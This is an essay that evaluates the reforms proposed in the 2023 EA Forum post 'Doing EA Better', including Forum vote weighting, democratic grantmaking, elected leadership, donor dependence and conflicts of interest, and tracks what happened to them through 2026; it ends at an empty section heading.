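# The reforms proposed in "Doing EA Better" (2023)

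## The post, its list of reforms and two ways to judge them

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members, known as EAs, try to find and carry out the most effective ways of doing good. Many give large parts of their income to charity, and some have donated organs to strangers. In his essay series *Getting it right*, David Thorstad (2026), a frequent critic of the movement, credits EAs with committing well over a billion dollars to global health. Other EAs work on existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. EA is a loose set of organisations with no head or membership roll. One of them, the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), runs the main conferences and a discussion site called the EA Forum. Most of the money comes from a few large donors, and in early 2023 the largest funder was Open Philanthropy.

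In January 2023 about ten EAs, signing as ConcernedEAs, posted *Doing EA Better* on the EA Forum, a critique of more than 20,000 words that ends with a long list of proposed reforms. Most of them worked on existential risk, and they thought their criticisms applied far more to that side of EA than to its work on poverty or animals. They wrote without pay, most of them living on short-term grants or savings, and they did not all agree with every point. They stayed anonymous because they feared for their careers and funding. They pointed to Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, researchers who said they lost friends, collaborators and mentors after writing a paper critical of how EAs study existential risk. ConcernedEAs later wrote that they would probably stay anonymous until influential people had shown, through some personal sacrifice, that such criticism was safe.

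"Doing EA Better" was mostly written before the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, although its publication date makes it look like a response. FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been one of EA's biggest donors. Some of the post's authors had been worried since 2017, and the conversations behind it took place in the summer of 2022. John Halstead, a researcher who wrote one of the longest replies, complained that people were using the collapse to argue for things unrelated to it. ConcernedEAs answered that they had written nearly all of the post before the crash, which had merely supplied an excellent example. That is a fair defence against the charge of opportunism, but it also partly supports Halstead's complaint, since nobody drew up the list of reforms by asking what would have prevented FTX's collapse.

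*Doing EA Better* argues that EA is too homogeneous, hierarchical and insular to notice its own mistakes. Its members come from similar backgrounds, defer to a small leadership and neglect whole disciplines that bear on their work. EA organisations select people for "value-alignment", which in the authors' account means accepting a package of views shared by the core institutions as well as aiming to do good. EAs welcome shallow critiques, such as a suggestion to rate some charity 12% higher, but resist what the authors call deep critiques, which question basic EA beliefs, practices or leading figures. Because a few connected funders pay for most of the work, anyone who makes a deep critique risks their income, so many people keep quiet. The authors acknowledged that part of this rests on personal experience they could not document without exposing themselves.

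### The list and its deadlines

The reforms stand under six headings: Critique, Epistemics (how EAs form their beliefs), Expertise & Rigour, Funding & Employment, Governance & Hierarchy, and Transparency & Ethics. The authors called the list preliminary and non-exhaustive, allowed that some of the ideas might not work, and asked readers who thought so to explain why. They were more confident than this suggests. An asterisk marks an idea they were less sure of, and only seven items have one:

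- a "counter foundation" to investigate EA and other philanthropy
- a large study of theories of change, meaning accounts of how an action is supposed to lead to its result
- outside vetting of policy recommendations
- a lottery for some grants
- public minutes of grantmakers' meetings
- full access for journalists
- a study of whether to appoint an ombudsman

For most of the rest they claimed a "reasonable degree of confidence" that EA should adopt them in some form.

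Italics mark the proposals that the authors took or adapted from Cremer, whose *EA Structural Reforms* is the main source for the list. Cremer wrote it for funders who had said on the Forum that they wanted to pay for criticism of EA. *EA Structural Reforms* consists of two lists of eight items each. List A contains the ideas Cremer was "pretty sure about", and she wanted EA to hire someone full time to work out the options for these and put one into practice. List B contains ideas she thought deserved research before anyone decided. She didn't include her reasons, but offered to write them down if she got a clear signal that it was worth her time.

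*Doing EA Better* includes all of List A, such as protection for whistleblowers, conflict-of-interest reporting in grantmaking and an end to on-stage "fireside chats" with leaders at conferences. It also includes all of List B, but without much of the original caution. Three of List B's ideas keep an asterisk: the counter foundation, access for journalists and the work on theories of change. The other five lose it: hiring more people from outside EA, setting up a red team (a group whose job is to attack the movement's own conclusions), surveying intellectual diversity, bringing in neglected academic fields, and democratising EA institutions. The change matters most for democratisation. Cremer thought that taking decisions on strategy, funding and hiring away from directors was worth investigating, but in the later list it is a firm recommendation with a three-year deadline. The authors warned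 readers not to take the edited versions for Cremer's own views.

Seventeen proposals have deadlines, and the authors added all but the two five-year ones, which come from Cremer. They said they wanted to make the reforms concrete, called the dates rough estimates and invited corrections from anyone who saw a structural barrier. In the table's second column, "EA" means the authors named no particular body.

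| Deadline | Who should act | Proposal | In Cremer's list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months (April 2023) | EA Forum | Rework karma, the score for posts, comments and users, and the comment system | No |
| 6 months (July 2023) | "EA" | Hold open conferences or assemblies on reform, such as a yearly forum of concerns | A (the forum) |
| 6 months | EA institutions | Feed the results of red-teaming into decisions | B (red team only) |
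| 6 months | Funding bodies | Publish a list of sources whose money they refuse | No |
| 6 months | Grantmakers | Commission outside evaluations of their work | No |
| 6 months | EA institutions | Make decision-making structures transparent | No |
| 6 months | EA institutions | List all funding sources, with amounts | A (without amounts) |
| 6 months | EA institutions | Set up whistleblower protection | A |
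| 12 months (January 2024) | "EA" | Set up a counter foundation* | B |
| 12 months | EA institutions | Create democratic means of constitutional change | No |
| 12 months | EA institutions | Set up regular independent audits | No |
| 12 months | "EA" | Publish a study of the case for an ombudsman* | No |
| 12 months | Institutions that profess moral uncertainty | Publish their policies for weighting ethical views | No |
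| 3 years (January 2026) | Large funders | Break up into smaller independent bodies | No |
| 3 years | EA institutions | Decide strategy, funding and hiring democratically | B |
| 5 years (January 2028) | EA institutions | Halve reliance on EA funders and tech billionaires | A (EA funders only) |
| 5 years | "EA" | Make funding decisions collectively | A |

By December 2026, every deadline except the two five-year ones had passed. Thirteen of the seventeen fell within the first year, when the leaders who would have had to meet them were still dealing with the aftermath of FTX. Cremer had asked for a paid person to work out how each of her surest ideas might be done. The later list replaces that step with deadlines, though most of its entries have none.

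### Specific and actionable

Jason (2023), a newcomer who worked outside EA, wrote about the lack of that middle step in *Moving Toward More Concrete Proposals for Reform*. Jason argued that discussing reform at a very high level was mostly unhelpful, because advocates could pass over the costs and sceptics could attack versions that nobody held. Jason had written most of the post before *Doing EA Better* came out, so the complaint is about discussions of reform in general, but it applies to much of the list.

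Jason's remedy was to pay for a paper of 2,000 to 3,000 words on each reform, which would describe it, estimate its costs and benefits, list the organisations it applied to and deal with the obvious obstacles. Twelve such papers, at 17 hours each and $60 an hour, would cost only $12,240, or $15,300 with a margin. Jason thought it unreasonable to expect critics to do this work unpaid with little prospect of success. Jason also thought the money should come at least partly from ordinary members, since people in power have a conflict of interest when deciding how much power to give up, and offered about $350 if enough others were interested.

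One commenter objected that EA is a movement, not an organisation, so each body has its own governance problem. Under *Moving Toward More Concrete Proposals for Reform*, Jason replied that some problems are too big for any single body. A small organisation can adopt a good whistleblower policy, but it cannot pay a whistleblower's legal costs or ensure that other EA employers will still hire them. This is a reasonable answer, but where the authors wrote that "EA should" set something up by a deadline, no particular person or body was responsible when the deadline passed.

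Buck Shlegeris raised a different objection in a long comment under *Doing EA Better*. Shlegeris worked in AI safety, had made grants for an EA fund, and placed himself in the social circle of powerful EAs. In his view the reforms had not happened because nobody able to make them happen had chosen to, and he thought the reason was that they were not very good. What he missed in the post was a theory of change of its own, and he went through the candidates:

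- **Persuading the people who run EA organisations.** The authors would then have to find out why those people disagreed and answer them on those points. Upvotes would not help. Nor would it be enough to show that a reform did some good, because busy people can take up only a few of the good ideas they hear.
- **Getting other EAs to apply pressure.** This works only if the pressure hurts. Shlegeris would care if the researchers he hoped to hire refused to work without a red-team process. He had much less reason to care if people who had merely pledged to give to charity drifted away.
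- **Relying on a duty of leaders to follow the members.** He thought that core organisations mostly recognised no such duty, and that they were right not to.
- **Starting rival organisations.** He would respect this far more than complaint, although he expected it to fail.

At the time, some people hoped for the third of these. In *Possible changes to EA, a big upvoted list*, posted on 18 January, Young (2023) proposed breaking such reforms into short entries for people to vote on. Young agreed that a core group governs EA, and concluded that reformers should give that group less to read and a strong signal of what the community wanted. If Shlegeris was right, even a clear signal would have had little effect.

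Several people objected to the comment. One, who also worked at an EA organisation, said Shlegeris had put the whole burden on volunteers rather than on the people paid to improve the movement. Shlegeris agreed that much of the burden lay with those people, but thought they were right to spend their time on things other than anonymous critical posts. He added that he would prefer a Forum without this commenter's critical writing, which he found unhelpful and distracting. Another reader warned that remarks like that, from someone of his standing, would push more people into anonymity. A further reply was that many of the proposals were about culture, so they needed wide support and a public post was the natural way to seek it. Shlegeris accepted this and said he had blurred the difference between proposals aimed at the community and those aimed at organisations.

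The point about culture seems right to me for a large part of the list, but it hardly applies to the seventeen dated items, nearly all of which need an organisation to act. The point about paid staff concerns fairness. It may be correct, but it doesn't explain how anything would get done. There is some evidence that influential people were paying attention. About a week after publication, the authors reported emails from "very high-profile" EAs and praised their willingness to discuss concrete actions, but did not say who had written or which actions they had discussed.

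These complaints suggest two tests. A proposal is specific if it names who should act, what observable thing they should do, and by when or how much. It is actionable if the people it addresses have the power and means to carry it out. The second test is easier to pass than Shlegeris's because it doesn't require that those people already wanted to act. The post was meant to persuade them, so it would be odd to mark a proposal down because they were still unconvinced in January 2023.

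"Doing EA Better" asked institutions that accept moral uncertainty to publish, within 12 months, their policies for weighting different ethical views. Someone who accepts moral uncertainty is unsure which ethical theory is right and gives weight to several. The proposal doesn't name any organisation, but each can tell whether it is included, and anyone can check whether it has published a policy by the deadline. The proposal is also actionable, since a director can have such a policy written and put on a website without a donor's consent or a vote. This would be harder for an organisation that had never settled on any weights, though it would have been useful to find that out.

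Elsewhere in its list, "Doing EA Better" says that EAs should stop assuming they are smarter than everybody else. This fails the first test completely because it addresses everyone, sets no date and describes a state of mind that no outsider can observe. The result of the second test depends on who is meant. A single reader can try to be humbler, and may do so because of the post, but no one can do it on behalf of several thousand other people. The post also includes no course, rule or hiring practice that an organisation could adopt to encourage humility.

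## Votes for members: the Forum, grants and leadership

Several proposals in "Doing EA Better" that have target dates would give ordinary EAs a vote on what people see on the EA Forum, on grants, and on who runs EA organisations.

### Equal votes on the Forum

A vote on the Forum moves a post or comment up or down the page and raises or lowers its author's karma, which determines how much the author's own votes count. According to the EA Forum's *Vote strength* page, as of June 2025, an ordinary vote counts for 1 point, or 2 from users with at least 1,000 karma. Users can also cast a strong vote by holding the button down. A strong vote counts for 1 point from a newcomer, 6 from someone with 1,000 karma and 9 from someone with 10,000, up to a maximum of 16.

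ConcernedEAs gave an example with 13 upvotes worth 1 point each and two strong downvotes worth 9 each. The score is 13 − 18 = −5, although 13 of the 15 voters were in favour. If every vote counted once, it would be 13 − 2 = +11. The authors thought the system encouraged groupthink, since people earn karma by writing what other EAs like and can then use it to sink what they dislike themselves. They gave the Forum three months to rework it and suggested five changes, starting with the one they were most confident about:

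- give every user equal voting weight
- let people vote on whether they agree with a post, separately from its karma, as they already could with comments
- add an option to sort by "controversial"
- stop hiding comments with low karma
- occasionally move low-karma comments to the top

The Forum has made the second change. On 2 October, more than five months after the deadline, *Forum update* (Hasselblad and Etherington, 2023) announced agree and disagree reactions on posts. Many users had asked for them in feedback threads, so it is hard to say how much "Doing EA Better" contributed. The Forum had also abolished strong agree and disagree votes that July, which made agreement voting more equal. However, agreement votes do not affect karma, the order of comments or what the Forum hides.

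The unequal weights were still in force in mid-2025, and users were still complaining about hidden comments. The October 2023 update also added a front-page section for high-karma comments, which is roughly the opposite of the fifth suggestion. The EA Forum's *Forum updates and new features* list runs to June 2026, and none of its titles mention controversial sorting or the promotion of low-karma comments, though a small feature might not be mentioned in a title.

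The people running the Forum more likely kept the vote weights because they thought the weights worked than because they lacked staff. Etherington (2026), in *EA Forum Update*, wrote that the Forum had less than one full-time engineer, who was busy rebuilding the whole site, but changing a table of vote weights looks like a small job. CEA also owns the Forum and needs nobody's permission to change it.

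Toby Tremlett, who took charge of the Forum in 2026, made the same point in a poll the year before. In *Poll*, Howard (2025) asked users whether voting power should scale with karma. It was one of several polls that users wrote for an event held from 28 April to 4 May (EA Forum, *DIY Debate Week*, 2025). Most people who explained their votes favoured some scaling, but several of them wanted less of it or a cap. Bob Jacobs, who strongly opposed scaling, warned that people put off by the karma system would already have left and so would not be voting.

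Tremlett argued that weighted votes kept moderation manageable and that users with high karma tended to have good judgement about what belonged on the Forum. A user called titotal replied that a Reddit forum about Excel had roughly three times the activity and managed with volunteers. Jason, the reformer whose costings appear above, partly agreed, but said the Excel forum probably never has to deal with anything like the collapse of FTX.

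*Proposing a change to how Karma is accrued* suggests a weaker link between karma and judgement. Its author, an undergraduate in electrical engineering, had passed 1,000 karma largely by joining discussions of sexual misconduct. The student's upvote on a global health post now counted twice as much as one from any of 12 out of 19 people who had written well-received posts on that subject, most of them experts at major EA organisations. This is an argument against the present weights, but it would support giving experts more weight in their own field as much as it would support giving everyone equal weight.

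Jacobs's more worrying complaint was that users have a reason to downvote an opponent's unrelated writing, because karma increases voting power. Jacobs had argued on the Forum against "human biodiversity", a euphemism for scientific racism, and reported losing karma on older posts, and voting power with it. The Forum's rules forbid such retaliation, and staff can investigate mass downvoting, but a few scattered votes are almost impossible to catch. Abraham Rowe thought that if the system did entrench a faction, there would be evidence by now, and that well-argued posts expressing unpopular views still got plenty of upvotes.

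Jason was concerned about comments being hidden and worked out two cases in which a comment ends up at −6. The table shows both beside the original example.

| Votes | Weighted score | Score if every vote counts once |
|---|---|---|
| 13 up at 1; two down at 9 | −5 | +11 |
| Nine up at 2; three down at 9, 8 and 7 | −6 | +6 |
| Four up at 6; five down at 6 | −6 | −1 |

Equal votes would give a positive score to the comment in the second row, which three people had voted down to −6 even though nine had upvoted it. They would help less with the comment in the last row, where opinion is split almost evenly and the problem is that a bare majority can hide a comment. Jason suggested counting at most a third of the votes on each side as strong, which would raise the second comment's score from −6 to +5, and hiding a comment only when downvoters clearly outnumber upvoters. Michael Dickens suggested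 that voting power could stop growing at 1,000 karma. Either idea would solve much of the problem without giving new accounts the same voting power as everyone else, which matters because people might vote from several accounts.

Jason had proposed another compromise in January 2023, in the comments on Young's list of reforms. Each reader would choose a karma formula, including one that counted all votes equally. This would suit readers who distrust weighted voting, but it would do little for an unpopular author if most people kept the default.

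The people who run the Forum have since moved further from the idea that votes can keep it healthy. Sarah Cheng, who was leaving the job of running it, wrote in *Moving on from the EA Forum* (2026) that the hands-off management of 2021 no longer fitted, because Cheng no longer trusted the community to correct itself well.

### Collective decisions on grants

The plan for making funding decisions collectively by 2028 comes almost entirely from Cremer and runs as follows:

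1. Choose a safe cause area and distribute small pots of money by different collective methods, such as rotating panels or panels chosen by lot. Subject experts always take part, with appropriate weight.
2. Meanwhile, have random samples of EAs evaluate the decisions of one existing funding committee.
3. Give every method a public phase, in which people collect and weigh arguments, and then a vote. This could be a simple majority or quadratic voting, where each further vote for the same option costs more than the last.
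4. Vary the size of the group. Some decisions would go to experts and a random sample, others to any EA or even to the wider public.

This plan is more careful than the rest of the democratic programme because it starts with trials and keeps the early stakes low. But it doesn't define a safe cause area, explain what result would justify moving from small pots of money to all EA funding, or make anyone responsible for starting. The second step is the easiest to act on. Any funder could show a random panel some of its past decisions, with the applicants' permission, and find out how often the panel disagreed. The funder would give up no power and would learn whether the later steps were likely to change anything.

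The nearest thing to a trial has been the EA Forum's donation election, in which users vote on how to divide a fund among charities. Staff built a voting tool for it as part of their work on the 2023 giving season (*Forum feature updates*). The fund for the 2025 election raised $15,000, according to Tremlett (2026) in *Propose a debate topic*. Jason put Open Philanthropy's spending at around $500 million a year, more than 30,000 times as much. The elections fit the idea of small pots, but they use an open vote among Forum users rather than a random panel that has studied the applications with experts.

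Turnout in other Forum votes gives some idea of how many people would take part. In July 2024 the Forum held a week of debate on whether the welfare of AI systems should be an EA priority. The *AI Welfare Debate Week retrospective* reports 558 voters, against a target of 50. That October users debated whether an extra $100 million would do more good for animals or for global health. The EA Forum's results show 564 votes, with an average of 0.70 on a scale from 0 (global health) to 1 (animals). No money depended on the answer, but if it had, animal and health charities would both have had good reason to send their supporters to the Forum that week.

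The $15,000 also unlocked a vote for Forum users on the topic of a debate week in early 2026. Under the rules in Tremlett's *Vote on our next debate week (CLOSED)* (2026), the suggestion with the highest karma would win, so established users had more say than new ones. Tremlett did not announce a winner when voting closed. According to a comment in *All of Toby Tremlett's Comments + Replies*, the leading topic touched on the Forum's policy about politics, and staff first had to work out which topics they could run. That may have been sensible, but it meant that staff kept a veto even over a debate topic.

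### Elected leaders and democratic institutions

"Doing EA Better" makes its most far-reaching proposals on governance. The authors set deadlines for democratic decision-making, and wanted members to elect EA's leaders regularly and be able to recall them for poor performance. They also wanted institutions to consider annual general meetings open to the wider community, and referenda on the most important decisions, such as whether to spend a large share of EA funds on helping to buy a social networking site.

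"Doing EA Better" called for democratic decisions on strategy by January 2026, but in 2025 CEA was still setting its own strategy in the usual way. Cheng had wanted the Forum to focus on good writing from a small group of strong contributors. This didn't fit CEA's goals, so the team worked on growth instead and cut the Forum's staff from about five full-time posts to about two.

The authors thought research and practical experience strongly supported democratic methods. One of their examples was Pol.is, an online tool used in Taiwan to look for agreement on public policy. Participants submit short statements and vote on each other's, and the software groups people who vote alike and identifies statements with support across the groups. The authors also cited worker-managed businesses and citizens' assemblies, in which a random sample of the public hears evidence and deliberates.

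Pol.is would be the easiest of these to bring into EA. It shows where people agree but leaves the decision to others, so a few outsiders joining in would do little harm. A citizens' assembly needs a list from which to draw its sample, and EA has no equivalent of a country's electoral roll. Self-managed businesses have a clear electorate in their workers, who live on what the business earns and so bear much of the loss from bad decisions. The staff of a donor-funded charity spend donors' money to help other people, and staff votes would represent neither the donors nor the beneficiaries. Good results in workers' cooperatives are therefore weak evidence that staff votes would work well at a grantmaker.

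The main objection was that the proposals didn't define who could vote. Halstead asked who would get a vote once votes controlled about $10 billion. In a comment under "Doing EA Better", Jason predicted that a large number of newcomers, many already committed to other causes, would join to gain a say over Open Philanthropy's $500 million a year, and that whoever controlled voter registration would end up controlling the money. Jason called the result "Democratic Altruism" and considered it a different movement, worth trying with a tiny share of Western charitable spending. But Jason didn't see why EA should make way for it, or why EA's donors should pay for it while other rich donors kept choosing their own grantmakers.

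Jason added that comparable charities such as World Vision do not crowdsource their big decisions. This part of the case is less convincing, because few people build their careers and friendships around World Vision, whereas EA members often build theirs around EA. That gives them a stronger claim to be heard, though not obviously a claim to control the money.

The question of who may vote came up again on 30 April 2025, when Joseph_Chu's *Debate Poll* (2025) asked whether some EA leadership positions should be elected. The poll was a poor measure of support because anyone who could imagine electing someone to even one post should have agreed. In the discussion, Neel Nanda saw no reasonable way to choose the voters. Jason, who had raised much the same problem in 2023, replied that most of civil society manages to do so. The US Chess Federation gives membership to anyone who pays the fee and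 hasn't been banned for misconduct, and it doesn't worry that checkers players will take over. A church governed by its congregation may ask prospective members to take a few classes, sign a statement of principles and attend an interview. EA could decide who is eligible by Forum karma or conference attendance.

Jason's two positions are consistent because the reply made an exception for organisations that spend a lot of donors' money, where people have reasons to want a vote other than belonging to the community. Membership rules can keep out people who have little to gain by joining, such as checkers players who want nothing that chess players have. But a $50 fee would not deter anyone who hoped to direct a $500,000 grant.

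Some EA groups already hold member elections. Julia Wise described how members of EA Norway and other Nordic groups pay a fee and are expected to travel to an annual meeting, where they elect people to various roles. Having to travel discourages people who don't care about the group from voting, but it also favours members who live in the host city. James Herbert, who works for EA Netherlands, said that elections were normal in the Nordic and Baltic countries, and believed that the Swiss, German and French organisations also had general assemblies, though less lively ones. Britain and the United States, two of EA's main hubs, hardly have national organisations.

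Wise found the system interesting but didn't think it would suit an international movement. One drawback was that elected officers often had little experience because they had held the post for less than a year. This is a serious weakness in the person members contact about problems in the community, who has to handle complaints about other members. Longer terms would help, as would Herbert's preferred arrangement, in which members elect a board that hires the staff.

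Herbert wanted to extend this to CEA, with national groups sending delegates to an international assembly that would elect CEA's board. This is the most practical version of the proposal so far, because it names the organisation and the post and lets each country settle its own membership. Delegates would still not control CEA's income, about 80% of which came from Open Philanthropy, according to Daniel Friedrich, another commenter. The donor would therefore keep a good deal of power over the elected board, which could lose most of its budget if the two fell out.

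Others doubted that elections were the right method. John Huang preferred sortition, the choice of decision-makers by random sample, because it uses people's time better. If 100 members each spend two hours on an election, they use 200 hours and nobody learns much about the candidates. Ten random members could instead spend 20 hours each reading applications and interviewing people. But ten is a small sample. If the membership were evenly divided, a random panel of ten would split 7–3 or worse about a third of the time. With 25 members, the top of Huang's suggested range, a split at least that lopsided would occur about one time in 23.

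GideonF argued that elections reward popularity, while EA needs a wider range of views and a way to hold leaders accountable. For accountability, GideonF suggested letting a defined group, such as people who had attended two major conferences or worked at certain organisations, petition to remove a leader. Removal would require a supermajority. This keeps the power of recall from "Doing EA Better" but drops the elections. It would also be harder to abuse, since outsiders who packed the vote could remove a leader but not choose the replacement.

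The next day, Aldred (2025) raised a still smaller idea in *Community Polls for the Community*. EA leaders discuss strategy at an invitation-only event called the Meta Coordination Forum, and Aldred asked whether about three of its roughly 30 participants should be independent EAs with a record of contributing to community discussion. Aldred's preferred way of choosing them was an election among EA Forum users. Three people could not outvote the rest, but they could report what other EAs thought and question the leaders in person. No charity would get a grant by recruiting supporters to vote in the election.

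## Funding, conflicts of interest and oversight

### Dependence on a few donors

Three of the proposals with deadlines in "Doing EA Better" concern who funds EA. The paper calls for breaking up large funders such as Open Philanthropy and EA Funds, which pools donations and passes them on, and for halving each institution's reliance on EA funders and tech billionaires by 2028. If EA had many funders, a vote on grants would matter less, because no single decision could move so much money. The paper also calls for funders to publish lists of sources whose money they refuse even when it is legal. It suggests tobacco, gambling, mass surveillance, arms, cryptocurrency and fossil fuels, each with a question mark.

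The most obvious reason for the funding reforms in "Doing EA Better" was the collapse of FTX. Much of the damage fell on Effective Ventures (EV), a pair of British and American charities that legally housed around a dozen projects, including CEA and EA Funds. Zachary Robinson, who took over the American charity in January 2023, wrote in *Reflections and lessons from Effective Ventures* that some EV projects spent money in 2022 that the FTX Foundation had promised but not yet paid, so they were really spending EV's general funds. EV later paid FTX's bankruptcy estate $26,786,503 (Robinson 2023, *EV updates*). Having more donors would have reduced the damage, but it wouldn't have stopped projects from spending promised money too early.

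"Doing EA Better" gave self-censorship as its second reason. It accepted that leading funders meant it when they told applicants they valued a range of views. But applicants could see that deep critiques rarely got money and that grantmakers had similar backgrounds. The authors had also heard grantmakers publicly dismiss scientific work because the researchers weren't value-aligned enough. Halstead replied that EAs had rewarded him for a critique of GiveWell, which recommends global health charities, even though he had argued that most of EA's money was poorly spent. His experience doesn't show how many other critics kept quiet.

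Breaking up a funder would reduce this fear only if the new bodies judged applicants separately. "Doing EA Better" described EA's most powerful people as a tight circle of current and former friends, flatmates and partners, and predicted that word of a heretical application would spread. If that circle also ran the new funders, having several might not feel very different to applicants from having one.

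"Doing EA Better" argued that AI took too large a share of grants for catastrophic risks. At Open Philanthropy, AI and engineered pandemics dominated this spending, with AI receiving far more. The paper argued that this priority rested on shaky forecasts and had been set by a small group of people with similar views. Several of its authors worked on AI risk themselves, and they objected to how much emphasis it received.

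### What it would mean to halve reliance

"Doing EA Better" doesn't give a baseline for its 50% target, a way to measure reliance or a source to replace the lost money. These gaps matter a lot for an organisation like CEA, which reportedly got about 80% of its income from Open Philanthropy. The table applies different readings of the target to an organisation with that share and a budget of $100.

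| Reading | Main donor | Others | Budget | Main donor's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $80 | $20 | $100 | 80% |
| Halve the donor's money and replace none of it | $40 | $20 | $60 | 67% |
| Halve the donor's share and keep the same budget | $40 | $60 | $100 | 40% |
| Halve the share while the donor gives as much as before | $80 | $120 | $200 | 40% |
| Halve the share without raising any new money | $13 | $20 | $33 | 40% |

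Depending on how the target is read, the organisation must lose two-thirds of its budget, raise six times as much from others, or do something in between. Replacing Open Philanthropy with thousands of small EA donors would make an organisation more resilient but wouldn't meet the target, because "Doing EA Better" says institutions should have to convince people outside EA that their work is good.

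In a comment on *Doing EA Better*, Jason argued that the community has little leverage over its funders because good ideas are easier to find than people willing and able to fund them. A movement can recruit many small and medium donors, but this takes years and uses money and energy that could have gone to its work. Jason also thought that a movement that accepted money only from spotless sources would often be left waiting for funds, and didn't want to give up bednets to meet that standard.

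This reply is a stronger objection to breaking up the funders than to the 50% target, because nobody can make a donor split a foundation. An organisation can look for other donors without permission, though it can't make them give. In 2023 Julia Wise of CEA, Ozzie Gooen of the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute and Sam Donald of Open Philanthropy reviewed ideas for reforming EA organisations. In *Project on organizational reforms in EA*, Wise (2023) reported that a wider range of funders who shared EA's aims seemed more clearly beneficial than many other changes, but harder to bring about. In a comment, Gooen called Open Philanthropy's position part of a "fairly unhealthy power imbalance".

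### Refusing money

Effective Ventures has adopted something like the proposal for a list of funding sources to refuse. It now checks the background of anyone who gives, or seems likely to give, more than $50,000, and keeps a list of people whose money it won't take. At least one project decided not to approach a donor as a result. But the list is internal and names individuals, while "Doing EA Better" proposed a public list and suggested industries to include.

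Robinson doubted that the new checks would have exposed FTX. EV's screening tool relies mainly on existing legal cases and reports of misconduct, and Robinson thought that finding the fraud would have taken at least an expert audit of FTX's accounts. A ban on cryptocurrency money would have kept out FTX's donations even if nobody had detected the fraud. It would also have turned away honest donors, and few EA organisations would have wanted such a ban while FTX was giving away millions. Still, a list of industries is easier to publish than a list of people, some of whom EV refuses because of judgements about their character rather than proven offences.

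### Funding in 2025 and 2026

Open Philanthropy has not broken up, but in November 2025 it changed its name to Coefficient Giving and turned its programme areas into funds that other donors can join. Coefficient Giving (2025) said it had always meant to serve more donors and had stayed separate from its main one, Good Ventures, for that reason. Good Ventures is the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, who made most of their fortune from Facebook and the software company Asana. In an interview with Stanford PACS (2026), Tuna also described the wider group of donors as a long-held hope. The change therefore shares an aim with some of the reforms proposed in "Doing EA Better", but the idea behind it predates them.

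Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) put total giving in 2025 at over $1 billion, up by more than half on 2024. Donors other than Good Ventures gave over $200 million, up from just over $100 million. These figures imply that Good Ventures' share fell from about 85% to about 80%, although its contribution grew from roughly $550 million to $800 million. Organisations that depend on Coefficient Giving therefore still depend mostly on the couple who fund Good Ventures.

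Technical AI safety received $157 million of the 2025 money, up from $46 million in 2024. Its share of the total rose from about 7% to about 15%, excluding work on AI governance. Global health has not lost out, however. Reid (2026) announced on 30 November, in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028*, that Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures have committed $4.5 billion to GiveWell's recommendations for 2026 to 2028.

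EA Funds moved over $35 million in 2022, and in 2023 it tried to become more independent of Open Philanthropy (*EA Funds organisational update*). In July 2025 it joined CEA instead of splitting up, and kept its four funds, as planned in *EA Funds and CEA are merging*. In 2026 the managers of one of them, the Long-Term Future Fund, decided to close it. Its remit was the long-term future in general, but it had come to deal mostly with AI. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* introduced a successor that won't support work on biological or nuclear risks unless the work also involves AI. The concentration on AI that "Doing EA Better" criticised is now official policy at this fund.

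Coefficient Giving is also paying for new funds. In *Request for Proposals*, Budiman (2026) invited applications from funds working on global health and wellbeing, and planned at least ten early grants of $200,000 to $10 million and at least three larger ones of $10 million to $50 million or more. Each fund should be able to attract and spend over $100 million from other donors. This may produce the smaller funders that "Doing EA Better" called for, although they will at first depend on Coefficient Giving.

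Many of the new donors will probably come from AI companies. Anthropic has pledged 5% of its shares to charity, and its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, according to KQED's *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) links a further $40 billion a year in giving to two stock market listings. EA organisations could therefore have many more donors by 2028 without becoming any less reliant on tech billionaires. The new money also creates a conflict of interest for groups that scrutinise AI companies, since the donors' wealth would depend on those companies.

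### Friends, housemates and former colleagues

"Doing EA Better" documents conflicts of interest involving personal relationships. In August 2019, conflict-of-interest statements from the Long-Term Future Fund showed that several grants had gone to the grantmakers' housemates and personal friends. Later posts promised stricter rules, but "Doing EA Better" says the fund then seemed to stop publishing such statements. It notes one known exception, which it attributes to the grantee's anonymity.

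People learned about these grants because the fund had disclosed them. If only funds that disclose are criticized, they have a reason to stop, so a rule for all grantmakers is better than relying on the more open ones to disclose voluntarily. "Doing EA Better" asked for detailed and comprehensive reporting, but reporting a conflict doesn't remove it. One commenter on Young's list of reforms wanted grant reviewers to take no part in decisions about their housemates.

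The 2023 reform project produced advice on conflict-of-interest policies for grantmakers. Wise and Gooen noted in their list of possible projects that organisations often have these rules for hiring but less often for grants, where good rules are hard to write. They also warned that a weak policy may get people to disclose conflicts without changing any decisions.

A similar question arose when the Long-Term Future Fund closed. Up to three-quarters of its remaining money will go mainly through Lightcone Commons, a new funding platform started by Oliver Habryka, one of the fund's managers. *Closing the LTFF* disclosed this, along with Lightcone's decision to waive its 5% in fees to avoid the appearance of a conflict. The other quarter, about $1 million, was meant as a seed grant for the fund's successor, so the waived fees would be roughly $150,000. The waiver addresses the direct financial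 interest, but the platform still gains a larger first round, and Habryka helps decide where the money goes.

"Doing EA Better" also proposed restrictions on moving quickly between funders and the organisations they fund. A funder would be barred from hiring a researcher who had received its money in the previous five years or so, and departing grantmakers would have to wait as long before joining a grantee. Its examples included Luke Muehlhauser, who left the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) for Open Philanthropy in 2015. Less than two years later, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000, and by 2023 it had given more than $14 million in total. Around 10% of Open Philanthropy's staff had worked at a single Oxford institute. "Doing EA Better" said it was not accusing anyone of malpractice.

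I think five years is too long to bar a funder from hiring its past grantees in a field this small. Where one funder pays for most of the research, nearly everyone who knows the subject well has recently had its money. The funder would have to hire outsiders, which "Doing EA Better" might have welcomed, but it would lose the people best able to spot a weak proposal. Keeping new staff away from decisions about their former employers would remove much of the conflict with less loss of expertise.

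People still move in both directions. Several long-serving AI strategists left Coefficient Giving in 2025. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, welcomed that outside research groups, some of them supported by Coefficient Giving, could now do such work. He mentioned in a footnote that his wife had joined MATS, a training programme that Coefficient Giving has funded since 2019. The five-year bar would not cover a tie like this, though a good disclosure policy would.

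### Testing grantmakers

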